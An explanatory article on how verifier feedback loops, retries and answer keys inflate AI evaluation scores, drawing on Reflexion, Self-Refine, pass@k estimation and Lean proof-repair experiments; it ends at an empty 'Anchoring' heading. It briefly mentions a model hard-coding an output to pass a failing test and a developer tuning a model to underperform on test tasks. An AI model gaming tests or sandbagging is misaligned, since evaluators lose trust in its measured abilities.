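# Verifier feedback loops in AI evaluations and what their scores measure

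## What a verifier loop is

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and reports how many it solves. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained to continue text. In the simplest design, the model answers each task once and a grading program marks the answer. A verifier loop adds a check before grading. If the answer fails the check, the model gets another try, usually with a message about what went wrong. This repeats until an answer passes or the model reaches a set limit.

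The two designs can give quite different scores for the same model. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 80 to 91 percent by adding a loop, without changing the model. Whether that eleven-point gain reflects anything about GPT-4 working alone depends on what happened inside the loop.

### The parts and the procedure

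The model produces attempts, each a complete output submitted for checking. The scaffold is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and controls what happens next. The verifier is whatever checks an attempt inside the loop. After a failed attempt, the scaffold sends the model a feedback message, which can be as short as "incorrect" or as long as a full compiler error. A stopping rule ends the loop, normally at the first accepted attempt or when the budget runs out. The scorer then determines whether the result counts as a success in the reported figure.

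```
given: a task and a budget of R attempts
history = empty
repeat up to R times:
    attempt = model(task, history)
    verdict, message = verifier(task, attempt)
    if verdict is "accept": stop
    add attempt and message to history
pass the last attempt to the scorer
```

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, write nearly the same procedure in symbols. A generator G produces a first solution y₀ to a problem x. In each later round r, a verifier V examines the previous solution and returns a pair (vᵣ, fᵣ), where vᵣ is "accept" or "reject" and fᵣ is feedback in plain language. After a rejection, G writes yᵣ from x, the previous solution and fᵣ. The notation is useful because it separates the verdict, which controls the loop, from the feedback, which changes what the model reads before its next attempt. A verifier that only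 ever replies "wrong, try again" gives a verdict but almost no feedback.

The designer chooses how much of the earlier attempts and feedback the model sees. Wu and Raghunathan show it the latest solution and its feedback. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) ran loops of up to 64 attempts at proving theorems. When a loop carried a history, they kept as many failed attempts as fit in about 24,500 characters, dropping the oldest first.

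The budget also needs a unit, such as submissions or messages. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), includes a ready-made agent, which is a model in a scaffold that lets it take actions such as running commands. The model calls a "submit" tool when it has an answer. It may submit once by default, but the evaluator can allow more attempts. The software then runs the task's own scorer on each submission and lets the model continue after a wrong one, according to the institute's *ReAct Agent* page. The reply to a wrong submission can be a fixed sentence or text that a function composes from the scores, according to the institute's *inspect_ai.agent* reference. The institute's *InterCode* page gives defaults of three incorrect submissions and 50 messages for a hacking benchmark in which the model searches for a hidden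 string.

Those two limits count different things. Between submissions, a model can run commands, read the output and change course without using up a submission. The submission limit is easy to set incorrectly. The changelog of the AI Security Institute's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* records a May 2026 correction to code that had used the turn limit as the agent's submission limit. With that error, a model could have submitted as many answers as the designers meant it to have turns.

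### One task through the loop

Suppose the task is to write a function that merges overlapping intervals. The loop's verifier is a suite of three tests. One contains two intervals that plainly overlap, 1–4 and 2–6. Another contains two that lie far apart. The third contains two that touch, 1–3 and 3–5, and its author expects 1–5 back. The model's first attempt is this:

```
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
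    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the intervals by start and goes through them in order. If the next interval starts before the last merged interval ends, the function updates the end of the merged interval; otherwise it starts a new one. The first two tests pass. On the touching pair, the comparison `3 < 3` is false, so the function returns both intervals unmerged. The scaffold sends the model the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In its second attempt, the model changes `<` to `<=`, all three tests pass, and the loop stops.

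The evaluator then runs a fourth test, which the loop never used, on the intervals 1–10 and 2–3. The second lies inside the first, so the right answer is 1–10. The function returns 1–3 because it overwrites the end point 10 with 3 instead of keeping the larger of the two. The first attempt had the same fault, but the feedback could not reveal it because no test in the loop exercised it.

The verifier and the scorer both worked correctly, but they ran different tests, so the verifier accepted the function and the scorer rejected it. If the evaluator had scored with the three loop tests, the published result would have been a solved task. Inspect's multiple-attempt setting uses the same check to verify attempts and to score them. This is reasonable when passing the check is more or less the task itself, as with finding a hidden string. It is riskier when the tests only sample a program's behaviour,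 because a score computed with the verifier's own tests can't reveal errors that those tests miss.

The gap also appears with real programs. Shinn and colleagues had the model write up to six tests of its own for each problem, ran the loop on those, and used the benchmark's tests only for scoring. On HumanEval, 1.4 percent of the programs that passed the model's tests failed the benchmark's. On MBPP, another collection of Python problems, the share was 16.3 percent, and the loop scored 77.1 percent, below plain GPT-4's 80.1. They attribute this to weak tests, which let a wrong program pass, so the loop submits it too early. They also argued that earlier systems that used a benchmark's own tests inside the loop could not legitimately report their results as single-answer accuracy.

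### What the common verifiers check

| Verifier | What it checks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | A program's behaviour on the inputs in the test suite | Faults on any other input |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof of a fixed formal statement | A formal statement that fails to capture the theorem someone had in mind |
| Answer key | Whether the final answer matches the stored one | Bad reasoning that lands on the right answer |
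| The same model | The text of the task and of the attempt | Errors that the model does not recognise as errors |
| Another model | The same text, plus any reference solution or marking guide that the evaluator supplies | Errors that the second model overlooks |

A person can also act as the verifier. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats expert human judgement as the standard for calibrating model-based graders, but warns that human judgement is slow and expensive.

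Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee on this list. Li and Li use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They point out that an accepted Lean proof establishes its statement, given the system's definitions and trusted axioms. Passing a finite set of software tests gives no comparable guarantee about a program, as the nested intervals example showed.

Checking a model's answer against an answer key is easy and usually accurate, but a person who asks a model a real question does not have the key. A verifier that uses information the person would lack is a privileged verifier. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of self-correction research, classes loops built on correct answers as unrealistic for this reason. One part of *Reflexion* used such a loop. For questions about Wikipedia articles, it compared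 each answer with the correct one and gave the model feedback on whether it had succeeded.

### Where the loops came from

Two papers from March 2023 gave these loops their familiar form. Earlier work had typically trained a separate model to do the revising. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model with three prompts: one to write an answer, one to criticise it, and one to revise it based on the criticism. All earlier drafts and criticisms stay in the prompt. The loop ends when the criticism contains a signal to stop or after a set number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments.

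The gain averaged about 20 percentage points across seven kinds of task, with much of it on tasks such as writing dialogue, where judges chose the better of two versions. On mathematics, GPT-4's score barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The problem was the checking, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good. When Madaan and colleagues used an outside source to determine whether the current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

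*Reflexion* splits the work into three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator judges the attempt, and a third component, also a language model, writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the actor reads before its next attempt. The actor's memory usually holds one to three of these reflections. The evaluator varied by task. In a text-based simulation of household chores, it could be a crude hand-written rule that triggered a reflection if the actor got the same response to the same action for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. With that rule, the system completed 130 of 134 chores.

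In mid-2024, Kamoi and colleagues reviewed these systems and found that loops worked well on tasks with reliable feedback from outside the model, such as the results of running code. For general tasks, they found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself when it was only prompted to criticise its own answers.

Wu and Raghunathan report a similar result two years later for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the science questions that were hardest for it, the model scored 1.5 percent with no loop and 2.1 percent with itself as verifier. They then trained a copy of the model as a verifier to imitate the criticism the model writes when given a reference solution. With that verifier, the loop scored 21.0 percent. The same model wrote the answers throughout, so the tenfold rise came from a better verifier.

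### Why evaluators use them

Testing a model with a plain query can understate what users will get from it. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* raises the same concern. A verifier loop is one form of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further tuning after training to bring out what a model can do.

METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, published guidelines that it called informed guesses. They describe three cases in which measuring a model exactly as it stands gives too low a result. Someone who steals or downloads the model can retrain it. If the model is widely released, a great many users will try different tricks. The developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

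METR sorts evaluation failures into those that reflect a real limit and those that a small fix would remove. It counts submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left among the easily fixed failures, and its remedy is to tell the model how much budget remains and remind it to check. A verifier loop also fixes this failure, but it goes further by giving the model the result of a check that the model did not have to devise or carry out.

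Some real work includes this kind of feedback. The Inspect documentation gives the example of an engineer who tries several fixes for a bug and runs tests on each one. A programmer with a good test suite can give a model the same feedback, but someone with an open question in chemistry usually can't. A high score from a loop with an answer key is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would answer that question.

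### What a loop may add to a score

The first version of the interval function failed the loop's tests, and the second passed. At least four things could explain the difference, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

First, the model had another attempt. Its output varies between attempts, so a model that writes `<=` half the time might well have done so on a second attempt from the original prompt, without any information about the first. Evaluators measure this effect with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

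The loop also used the tests to choose which version to keep. Someone with both versions but no tests would have to guess, so a second attempt would help them less.

The message also provided information. It included an input and the expected output, which settled whether touching intervals count as overlapping, a question the task had left open. Li and Li note that a repair prompt combines an instruction to retry, a notice of failure, a diagnostic (the description of the particular error) and the failed attempt. Any of these might help or do harm.

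Finally, the failed test gave the model a target and put pressure on it to satisfy the verifier. Changing `<` to `<=` passes all three tests, but so would adding a line that returns 1–5 whenever the input is exactly 1–3 and 3–5.

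## How retries and a stopping rule raise the score

In blind resampling, the scaffold discards each failed attempt and sends the model the original prompt again, with no feedback. The model gets no information from earlier attempts, but if the verifier never makes a mistake, the score can still increase several-fold.

### What extra attempts are worth

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

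```
pass@k for one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A benchmark's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over its tasks. If attempts are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 19 percent for two attempts, 41 for five and 65 for ten. Stopping at the first success doesn't change these figures, but it reduces the average number of attempts in a loop with a limit of ten to 6.5.

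The formula applies to one task at a time, not to a benchmark average. A model could score 10 percent with single attempts on each of two benchmarks and still get different scores with ten attempts. If every task on the first has p = 0.1, ten attempts solve 65 percent of them. If half the tasks on the second have p = 0.2 and the model can't do the rest at all, ten attempts solve 89 percent of the feasible half, or 45 percent of the whole benchmark. Extra attempts have diminishing returns on any one task, so for a given average, uneven difficulty always lowers pass@k.

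Problems in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 independent answers per problem, with no feedback between them. Gemma-2B, a small open model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1 percent with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 86 percent with 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and requests from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. If those problems had been equally hard, it would have solved practically 100 percent with 250 attempts.

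Those increases are still large, and they can reverse a ranking. In the same scaffold, the DeepSeek model scored 29.6 percent with five attempts per issue, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 26.7 percent and GPT-4o's 24.0 percent with one attempt each. If a table gives one model a retry loop and the others a single attempt, the differences in score partly reflect the number of attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

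Running k attempts once per task and counting the tasks with a success gives a noisy estimate. It is better to run a larger number N and use all of them. If c of the N attempts are correct, the estimator that Brown and colleagues take from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues is:

```
estimate = 1 − choose(N − c, k) / choose(N, k)
```

Here choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a items. The fraction is the share of k-attempt selections that contain no correct answer. Each selection has probability (1 − p)^k of being all wrong, so the expected value of this share is also (1 − p)^k, and the estimate is right on average for any N of at least k.

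Putting c/N into the first formula as if it were p gives a result that is too low on average, for the same reason that uneven difficulty lowers pass@k. The value of c/N scatters around the true p, and the curve of pass@k against p bends downward. With 20 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 10, this shortcut gives 65 percent and the estimator gives 76 percent. Either figure is unreliable for a single task, but the estimator's errors, unlike the shortcut's, cancel when the evaluator averages over a benchmark.

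### One success in k, or k in k

The opposite of pass@k, sometimes written pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts are correct, which is p^k for one task. The gap between the two measures can be large, and it can differ between models with the same single-attempt score. A model with p = 0.8 on every task has a pass@10 of almost exactly 100 percent but gets all ten attempts right only 11 percent of the time. A model that always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the others scores 80 percent on both measures.

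The measure that matters depends on what the user can check. A mathematician with a proof checker can throw away nine failed proofs and keep the tenth. Someone who acts on every answer as it arrives needs all of them to be right, so a high pass@10 is of little use to them.

Without a checker, producing a correct answer among many attempts may not raise the score much. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of harder mathematics problems, and it produced at least one correct answer for 82.9 percent of them after 100 attempts and 98.4 percent after 10,000. They then tried to pick the final answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers). Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement with either method was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. At 10,000 attempts, picking answers with the key would therefore score 57 points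 higher.

Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school-level word problems that had reached the correct number and found valid reasoning in over 90 percent of them, so most were not lucky guesses. But guessing is more likely to succeed on a question with four listed options than on one that requires a number.

### Stopping when the key says "correct"

So far each attempt has started from scratch. In most loops the model revises its previous answer, and a revision can make things worse. Suppose a share a of the answers is right before a round of revision. Revising puts right a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. If the loop uses an answer key to decide which answers to revise, it never touches a right one:

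```
with the key:     a + (1 − a)f
without the key:  a + (1 − a)f − ab
```

The first expression can't be less than a, however bad the feedback is. The second exceeds a only if a is below f/(f + b). For example, a model might be right 80 percent of the time at first, then fix a fifth of its errors on review and spoil a tenth of its correct answers. Its accuracy rises to 84 percent with the key and falls to 76 percent without it, although the model and its revisions are the same in both cases.

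Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran both versions in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to judge for itself whether to keep its answer. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). All figures are percentages.

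| Model and test | One answer | Key stops the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

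Every score rises, but only with the answer key. Earlier papers had reported the gains in the third column as evidence of self-correction. Huang and colleagues reject that reading because the key is a privileged verifier.

GPT-3.5's fall from 75.8 to 38.1 on CommonsenseQA is the most quoted figure and the least typical. On GSM8K, the model kept its first answer 74.7 percent of the time. It switched far more often on CommonsenseQA, which Huang and colleagues attribute to wrong options that look relevant and a review prompt that biases the model towards changing its answer. The wording of the review prompt matters a good deal. When they asked Llama-2 to report any serious problems in a GSM8K answer that might or might not be correct, its score fell from 62.0 to 43.5. When they asked it to verify the answer and explain, its score fell only to 58.0. GPT-4's figures on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA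 come from 200 questions each, so a two-point drop there is small enough to be chance. The evidence for a general decline is that scores fell in so many of the comparisons.

### Do models manage without the key?

These are 2023 models, and the literature since then is less uniform. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues explains some of the disagreement. They criticise some experiments for using the answer key to decide when to stop, which leaves out the damage that revision does to correct answers. Others start the loop from a needlessly poor first answer. Kamoi and colleagues found that, for some tasks, *Self-Refine* had used faulty instructions or examples for the first answer and proper ones for the revision.

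Huang and colleagues tested one such case, a task of writing text that contains a required set of words. With the original prompts, the score rose from 53.0 to 61.1 after self-correction. When they put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi and colleagues allow for exceptions where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check the names one by one. For everything else, they call for the strongest first prompt available. Under their checklist, anyone who claims that a loop beats other methods must also compare it with methods that use similar amounts of compute, such as majority voting. Loops sometimes do worse. When Huang and colleagues had copies of ChatGPT debate their answers to GSM8K, the debate scored 83.0 percent with nine responses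 per question, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2 percent.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found more favourable results in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which tests a range of correction methods on their benchmark, CorrectBench. Averaged over models, *Self-Refine* scored 1 to 22 points higher than a plain prompt on all six tests where they tried it. *Reflexion* without outside tools scored lower than the plain prompt on five of six, including a 19-point drop on GSM8K. On that test, asking the model to reason step by step did as well as *Self-Refine*, at 92.0 percent against 91.7.

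The 22-point gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. With a plain prompt, the models averaged 18.6 percent, below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Llama 3.1 70B scored 15.6 percent. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reported 53 percent for the same model on a different sample of GPQA. The CorrectBench baseline probably lost marks for something other than wrong answers, perhaps for answers in a form that the grader couldn't read. If so, a second pass that only restated the answer in a readable form would count as a correction.

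Tie and colleagues also measured f and b directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions. On HotpotQA, it corrected 52.1 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7 percent of right ones. The formula gives a net gain of only 0.2 points, because a model that starts at 88.3 percent has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. The net gain on AQUA, a mathematics test, is also 0.2 points. Only GPQA, with its doubtful baseline, shows a large gain.

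Tie and colleagues found that added correction brought only marginal gains for models trained to reason at length before answering, and they suggest that such models already check themselves as they go. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives some support to this. The experimenters planted errors in the models' reasoning on school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right answer while leaving the error uncorrected in the text in 55 to 78 percent of cases, and corrected it openly in under 6 percent. So the models can recover from a mistake without correcting it in the text. A loop without an answer key requires a different ability, which is judging a finished answer.

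Stronger models don't necessarily repair a larger share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the share of errors corrected was 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for GPT-3.5 and a Claude model as for a more accurate DeepSeek model. It attributes this to strong models making deeper errors. Selection would produce the same pattern: the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly ones it has a low chance of getting right on any attempt, so a retry is likely to fail too. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that in small models, with or without reasoning training, accuracy tends to fall as self-correction gets longer. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect may vary by task, so a general yes or no is the wrong thing to look for.

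Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. When a model checked its own answers, the loop spoiled 10.9 percent of the right ones and fixed 6.2 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, any model that starts with more than 36 percent right ends with a lower score. The damage was concentrated in runs that reached the round limit, where 77.4 percent of initially correct answers ended up wrong. They improved the stopping rule so that the loop returns the first answer if it ends without the model accepting one. That produced a net gain overall, usually a modest one. On GPQA, a prompt that made the 120-billion-parameter model write one reasoning step at a time raised its score from 45 to 66 percent before any correction, and the loop with the new rule brought it to 69.

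On this evidence, capable models gain little from reviewing their finished answers without an answer key, and the review can easily make the answers worse. The tests don't include the strongest models of 2026, which may judge their own work better.

### Elimination in multiple choice

When the answer comes from a short list, the word "wrong" helps more than another attempt alone would, because it rules out an option. Someone who knows nothing about a four-option question but never repeats a rejected choice has a 25 percent chance of finding the answer by the first attempt, 50 percent by the second, 75 percent by the third and 100 percent by the fourth. For someone who forgets earlier attempts and picks at random each time, the chances are 25, 44, 58 and 68 percent. After three different options have been rejected, only the correct one remains, though the evaluator may think the feedback contains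 no hint.

Guessing by elimination could account for most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five options, so four remain after a wrong first answer, and two more rounds let a guesser try two of them. Guessing would correct half of the 24.2 percent of questions that GPT-3.5 first got wrong, raising its score to 87.9 percent, compared with the 89.7 percent it scored with the loop. GPT-4 made less use of the retries, correcting only about a fifth of its errors under the same rule, perhaps because it tends to stick to its first answer.

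The same question applies to a more recent and more striking result from Samanta and colleagues. In their main experiment, an answer key tells the loop whether the final answer is wrong. If it is, the model picks out the first faulty step in its reasoning, and the scaffold cuts the text there and has the model continue from that point. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model by current standards, scored 20 percent on 100 GPQA questions with an ordinary prompt and 63 percent with this loop. A majority vote over ten answers, without the key, scored 23 percent.

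Samanta and colleagues give a limit of ten rounds for the methods they compare against. With their own method, the model averaged 8.9 rounds across all the tests on problems that took more than one correction. Guessing among four options without repeating an answer takes at most four attempts, so elimination could account for more than the entire gain. With the step-by-step format, the model scored 22 percent before any correction, which left 78 questions wrong, and the loop recovered 41 of them. Randomly trying an average of 1.6 of the three remaining options per question would recover as many.

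Elimination could therefore raise the score, and a comparison across tests suggests that it produced much of the gain. The table gives this model's results with the answer key, in percent. The last column is the share of first-attempt errors that the loop corrected, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Test | Form of the answer | First attempt in the loop | End of the loop | Errors put right |
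|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Free | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| MATH, hardest level | Free | 9 | 27 | 20 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | Free | 18 | 37.5 | 24 |
| GPQA | Four options | 22 | 63 | 53 |
| CommonsenseQA | Five options | 59 | 88 | 71 |

The loop repaired more than half of the errors when the model could pick from a list of answers, but at most a quarter when it had to produce the answer itself. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the format may not explain the whole difference. But comparing models by size also suggests that format matters. Samanta and colleagues attribute the gains to finding the faulty step, which they show larger models do more precisely. On GPQA, however, the 3-billion-parameter model corrected 53 percent of its errors and the 120-billion-parameter model corrected 38 percent.

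Elimination can't explain all of the paper's results, because Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 42 to 77.5 percent on the AMC problems, which have no answer options to eliminate. That test has only 40 problems, though, and the gains could still come from ordinary retries. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether their method corrects errors or succeeds through structured resampling.

The paper's closest comparison doesn't establish how much of the rise from 20 to 63 percent the answer key would have produced by itself. A version of the loop for ordinary, unstructured reasoning had the same key and got the 3-billion-parameter model only to 22 percent on GPQA, but it also made far fewer attempts. Across all the tests, 65 problems went beyond one correction, with an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 338 problems and 8.9 rounds for the structured version. A fairer control would be pass@10 on the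 same questions, where the model gives ten independent answers and the key is used to pick out a correct one if there is one. The majority vote also uses ten answers but not the key, so it can't isolate the key's effect.

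## What the content of the feedback adds

Feedback from an answer key can raise a model's score sharply even when the only message is "wrong". Most loops send the model more than that, and evaluators often attribute the improvement to the extra content. This is hard to check because the model usually also gets another attempt, a repeated instruction and a copy of its failed answer.

### How much a message can tell

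For the interval function that left 1–3 and 3–5 unmerged, a bare failure notice would be "the function is incorrect". A diagnostic would add the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. A more specific message would locate the error in the comparison on the fourth line. A hint from someone who knows the solution could give even more information, such as "touching intervals count as overlapping".

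Telling a model only that its answer is wrong gives it little information, unless the answer comes from a short list and the model can eliminate options. Learning that one proof failed rules out almost none of the other proofs it could write. Telling the model where the error is can help much more. Li and Li cite a 2024 paper by Tyen and colleagues in which models that could not find errors in reasoning could correct them once given the location.

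A diagnostic needs only a compiler or a test suite, but a hint based on the solution needs a privileged verifier.

### Controls that isolate the message

The apparent value of feedback depends on what it is compared with. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) tested a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on 378 short Python problems. The model solved 56.6 percent with its first answer and 68.8 percent after up to eight retries with test output, a gain of 12 points. With blind resampling, where each retry started afresh from the original prompt, it solved 74.9 percent, six points more than with feedback.

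Blind resampling measures what another attempt is worth. Further controls take the rest of the message apart:

| Control | What the model sees on a retry | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | The task and a statement that the last attempt failed | The effect of being told about the failure |
| Failed attempt without a diagnostic | The task, the notice and the failed attempt | The effect of seeing its own earlier output |
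| Placebo feedback | A message that looks like a real diagnostic but has no relevant content | The effect of the content, as opposed to having any message there |
| Failed attempt hidden | The task, the notice and the real diagnostic | Whether the diagnostic is useful by itself |

Placebo feedback, such as an error message from another problem, serves as a control, like the inert pill in a drug trial. A control is needed because any block of error text makes the prompt longer and may change how the model writes, whatever the text contains. If a real compiler error helps no more than the placebo, any improvement came from something other than its content. The comparison is fairest when the two messages have the same length and concern the same type of error.

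Before the placebo studies, Olausson and colleagues (2024) questioned self-repair on these grounds in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, which compared the compute needed to repair a program with the compute needed to draw more samples. According to Li and Li's summary, the gains from repair were modest and uneven, and independent resampling could match them. Other researchers had found error messages crucial for repairing proofs. Li and Li designed their experiments to find out how both results could be true.

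### One repair step in Lean

Li and Li tested two frozen models, which received no training during the experiment. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with extended reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in Lean proofs. From MiniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems written in Lean, they kept the 167 that Qwen rarely solved. They tested Qwen on all of these and DeepSeek-Prover on 137 of them.

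For each problem and model, they stored one failed proof and its compiler error. They built several versions of the retry prompt and sampled four new proofs from each. A problem counted as solved if Lean accepted at least one of the four. Because the failed proof stayed the same, the versions differed only in what the model read. In an ordinary loop, the versions would soon have had different histories.

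The table gives the number of problems solved. Every prompt contained the theorem and the line "Produce a correct, complete proof."

| Added to the prompt | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retrying) | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and correct error | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and a random other problem's error | 39 | 32 |
| Notice and another problem's error of similar type and length | 47 | 32 |
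| Notice and own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, own failed proof and correct error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, own failed proof and a random other problem's error | 26 | 16 |
| Notice, own failed proof and another problem's error of similar type and length | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

Full repair, in which the model sees its failed proof and the correct error for it, did not beat plain retrying for either model. Qwen solved five fewer problems with full repair, a difference small enough to be chance, but DeepSeek-Prover's fall from 34 to 12 is too large to be chance.

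Adding the model's failed proof to the failure notice cut Qwen's count from 33 to 18 and DeepSeek-Prover's from 35 to 14. When Li and Li replaced it with a failed proof of another theorem, the counts rose to 42 and 33. The loss therefore came from the model's own attempt at the same theorem, not from a longer prompt full of broken Lean code.

When Qwen could see its failed proof, the correct error message raised the number of problems it solved from 18 to 40, while errors from other problems raised it only to 26 or 27. So about 13 of the 22 additional problems depended on having the right error. When the failed proof was hidden, the correct error had no clear advantage over a wrong one. Li and Li checked this with 16 more attempts per problem and estimated success within four attempts at 22.5 percent with correct errors and 20.8 percent with random wrong ones, a difference that could be due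 to chance. For Qwen, the error message mostly offset the harm done by showing the failed proof.

Much of that repair came from one kind of mistake. Fifty of Qwen's stored proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language, which the checker rejects. On those problems, Qwen solved 8 when shown only the failed proof, 25 when also shown the correct error message, and 31 by plain retrying. Seeing an old-style proof in the prompt led it to write more of them, and the error message partly countered this. On the other 117 problems, adding the correct error message raised the count only from 10 to 15, a difference that could be due to chance.

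DeepSeek-Prover's errors suggest one reason why its diagnostics had so little effect. The compiler reported an unknown name in 18 cases, and each time the name had been valid in an older version of Lean's mathematical library. For example, `div_le_iff` had become `div_le_iff₀`. The error showed that the old name no longer worked but didn't give the new one, which may not have been in the model's training data.

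The wording around the feedback mattered more than the feedback did. With the theorem alone, Qwen solved 15 problems. Adding the line asking for a correct, complete proof raised that to 45, and the median response grew from about 800 characters to 3,000. Adding a string of random words to that line gave 42 to 49, depending on the string. Without the line, the correct diagnostic recovered only 5 problems instead of 22. An evaluator who used the plain theorem for the first attempt and the full repair prompt for retries would see a rise from 15 to 40, which is smaller than the rise from adding the line without any feedback.

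Thirty of the problems in both sets use a notation that the current Lean library can't read, so every condition failed on them. Leaving them out makes the differences somewhat larger but doesn't change the conclusions.

### Sixty-four attempts

Testing a single repair step could understate the value of feedback if its benefits build up over repeated repairs. Li and Li therefore ran loops of up to 64 attempts. Each model had its own set of 11 problems, with ten loops per condition on each problem. The table gives the percentage of loops that found a valid proof. The figures for fresh attempts are estimates from 640 independent proofs per problem.

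| What the model saw from earlier attempts | Qwen | DeepSeek-Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 62.8 | 75.3 |
| Correct errors only | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Wrong errors of similar type and length only | 57.3 | 81.8 |
| Failed proofs only | 22.7 | 24.5 |
| Failed proofs and correct errors | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Failed proofs and wrong errors of similar type and length | 20.9 | 22.7 |

As in the single step, showing the models failed proofs lowered success for both, and adding the correct error messages recovered part of the loss for Qwen but none of it for DeepSeek-Prover. With 11 problems per model, the uncertainty is large. For Qwen, full repair scored 18 points lower than fresh attempts, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −42 to +5 points, so the true difference could be zero. For DeepSeek-Prover, full repair scored 51 points lower, with an interval from −66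 to −35.

For Qwen, the comparison between repair and fresh attempts depends on the number of attempts. After four attempts, full repair had solved 25 percent and fresh attempts 24 percent. After 16, full repair had solved 36 percent and fresh attempts 46 percent, and the gap kept growing. Repair could therefore look as good as retrying in an evaluation that allows only three or four attempts, but much worse in one that allows more.

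Counting attempts also favours repair, because a repair prompt carries its history with it. On Qwen, an attempt with failed proofs and errors took about 9,100 tokens of input on average, while a fresh attempt took 115. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Li and Li repeated the comparison with an equal number of tokens for each loop:

| What counts towards the budget | Model | Tokens per loop | Full repair minus fresh attempts, in points |
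|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Qwen | 200,000 | −25.9 |
| Input and output | DeepSeek-Prover | 200,000 | −73.5 |
| Output only | Qwen | 20,000 | −0.4 |
| Output only | DeepSeek-Prover | 5,000 | −28.2 |

Repair's best result was a tie on Qwen, and only when reading the history was not counted against it. The 26-point deficit on Qwen is somewhat uncertain because it falls just short of statistical significance in one of the paper's two tests.

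### Anchoring

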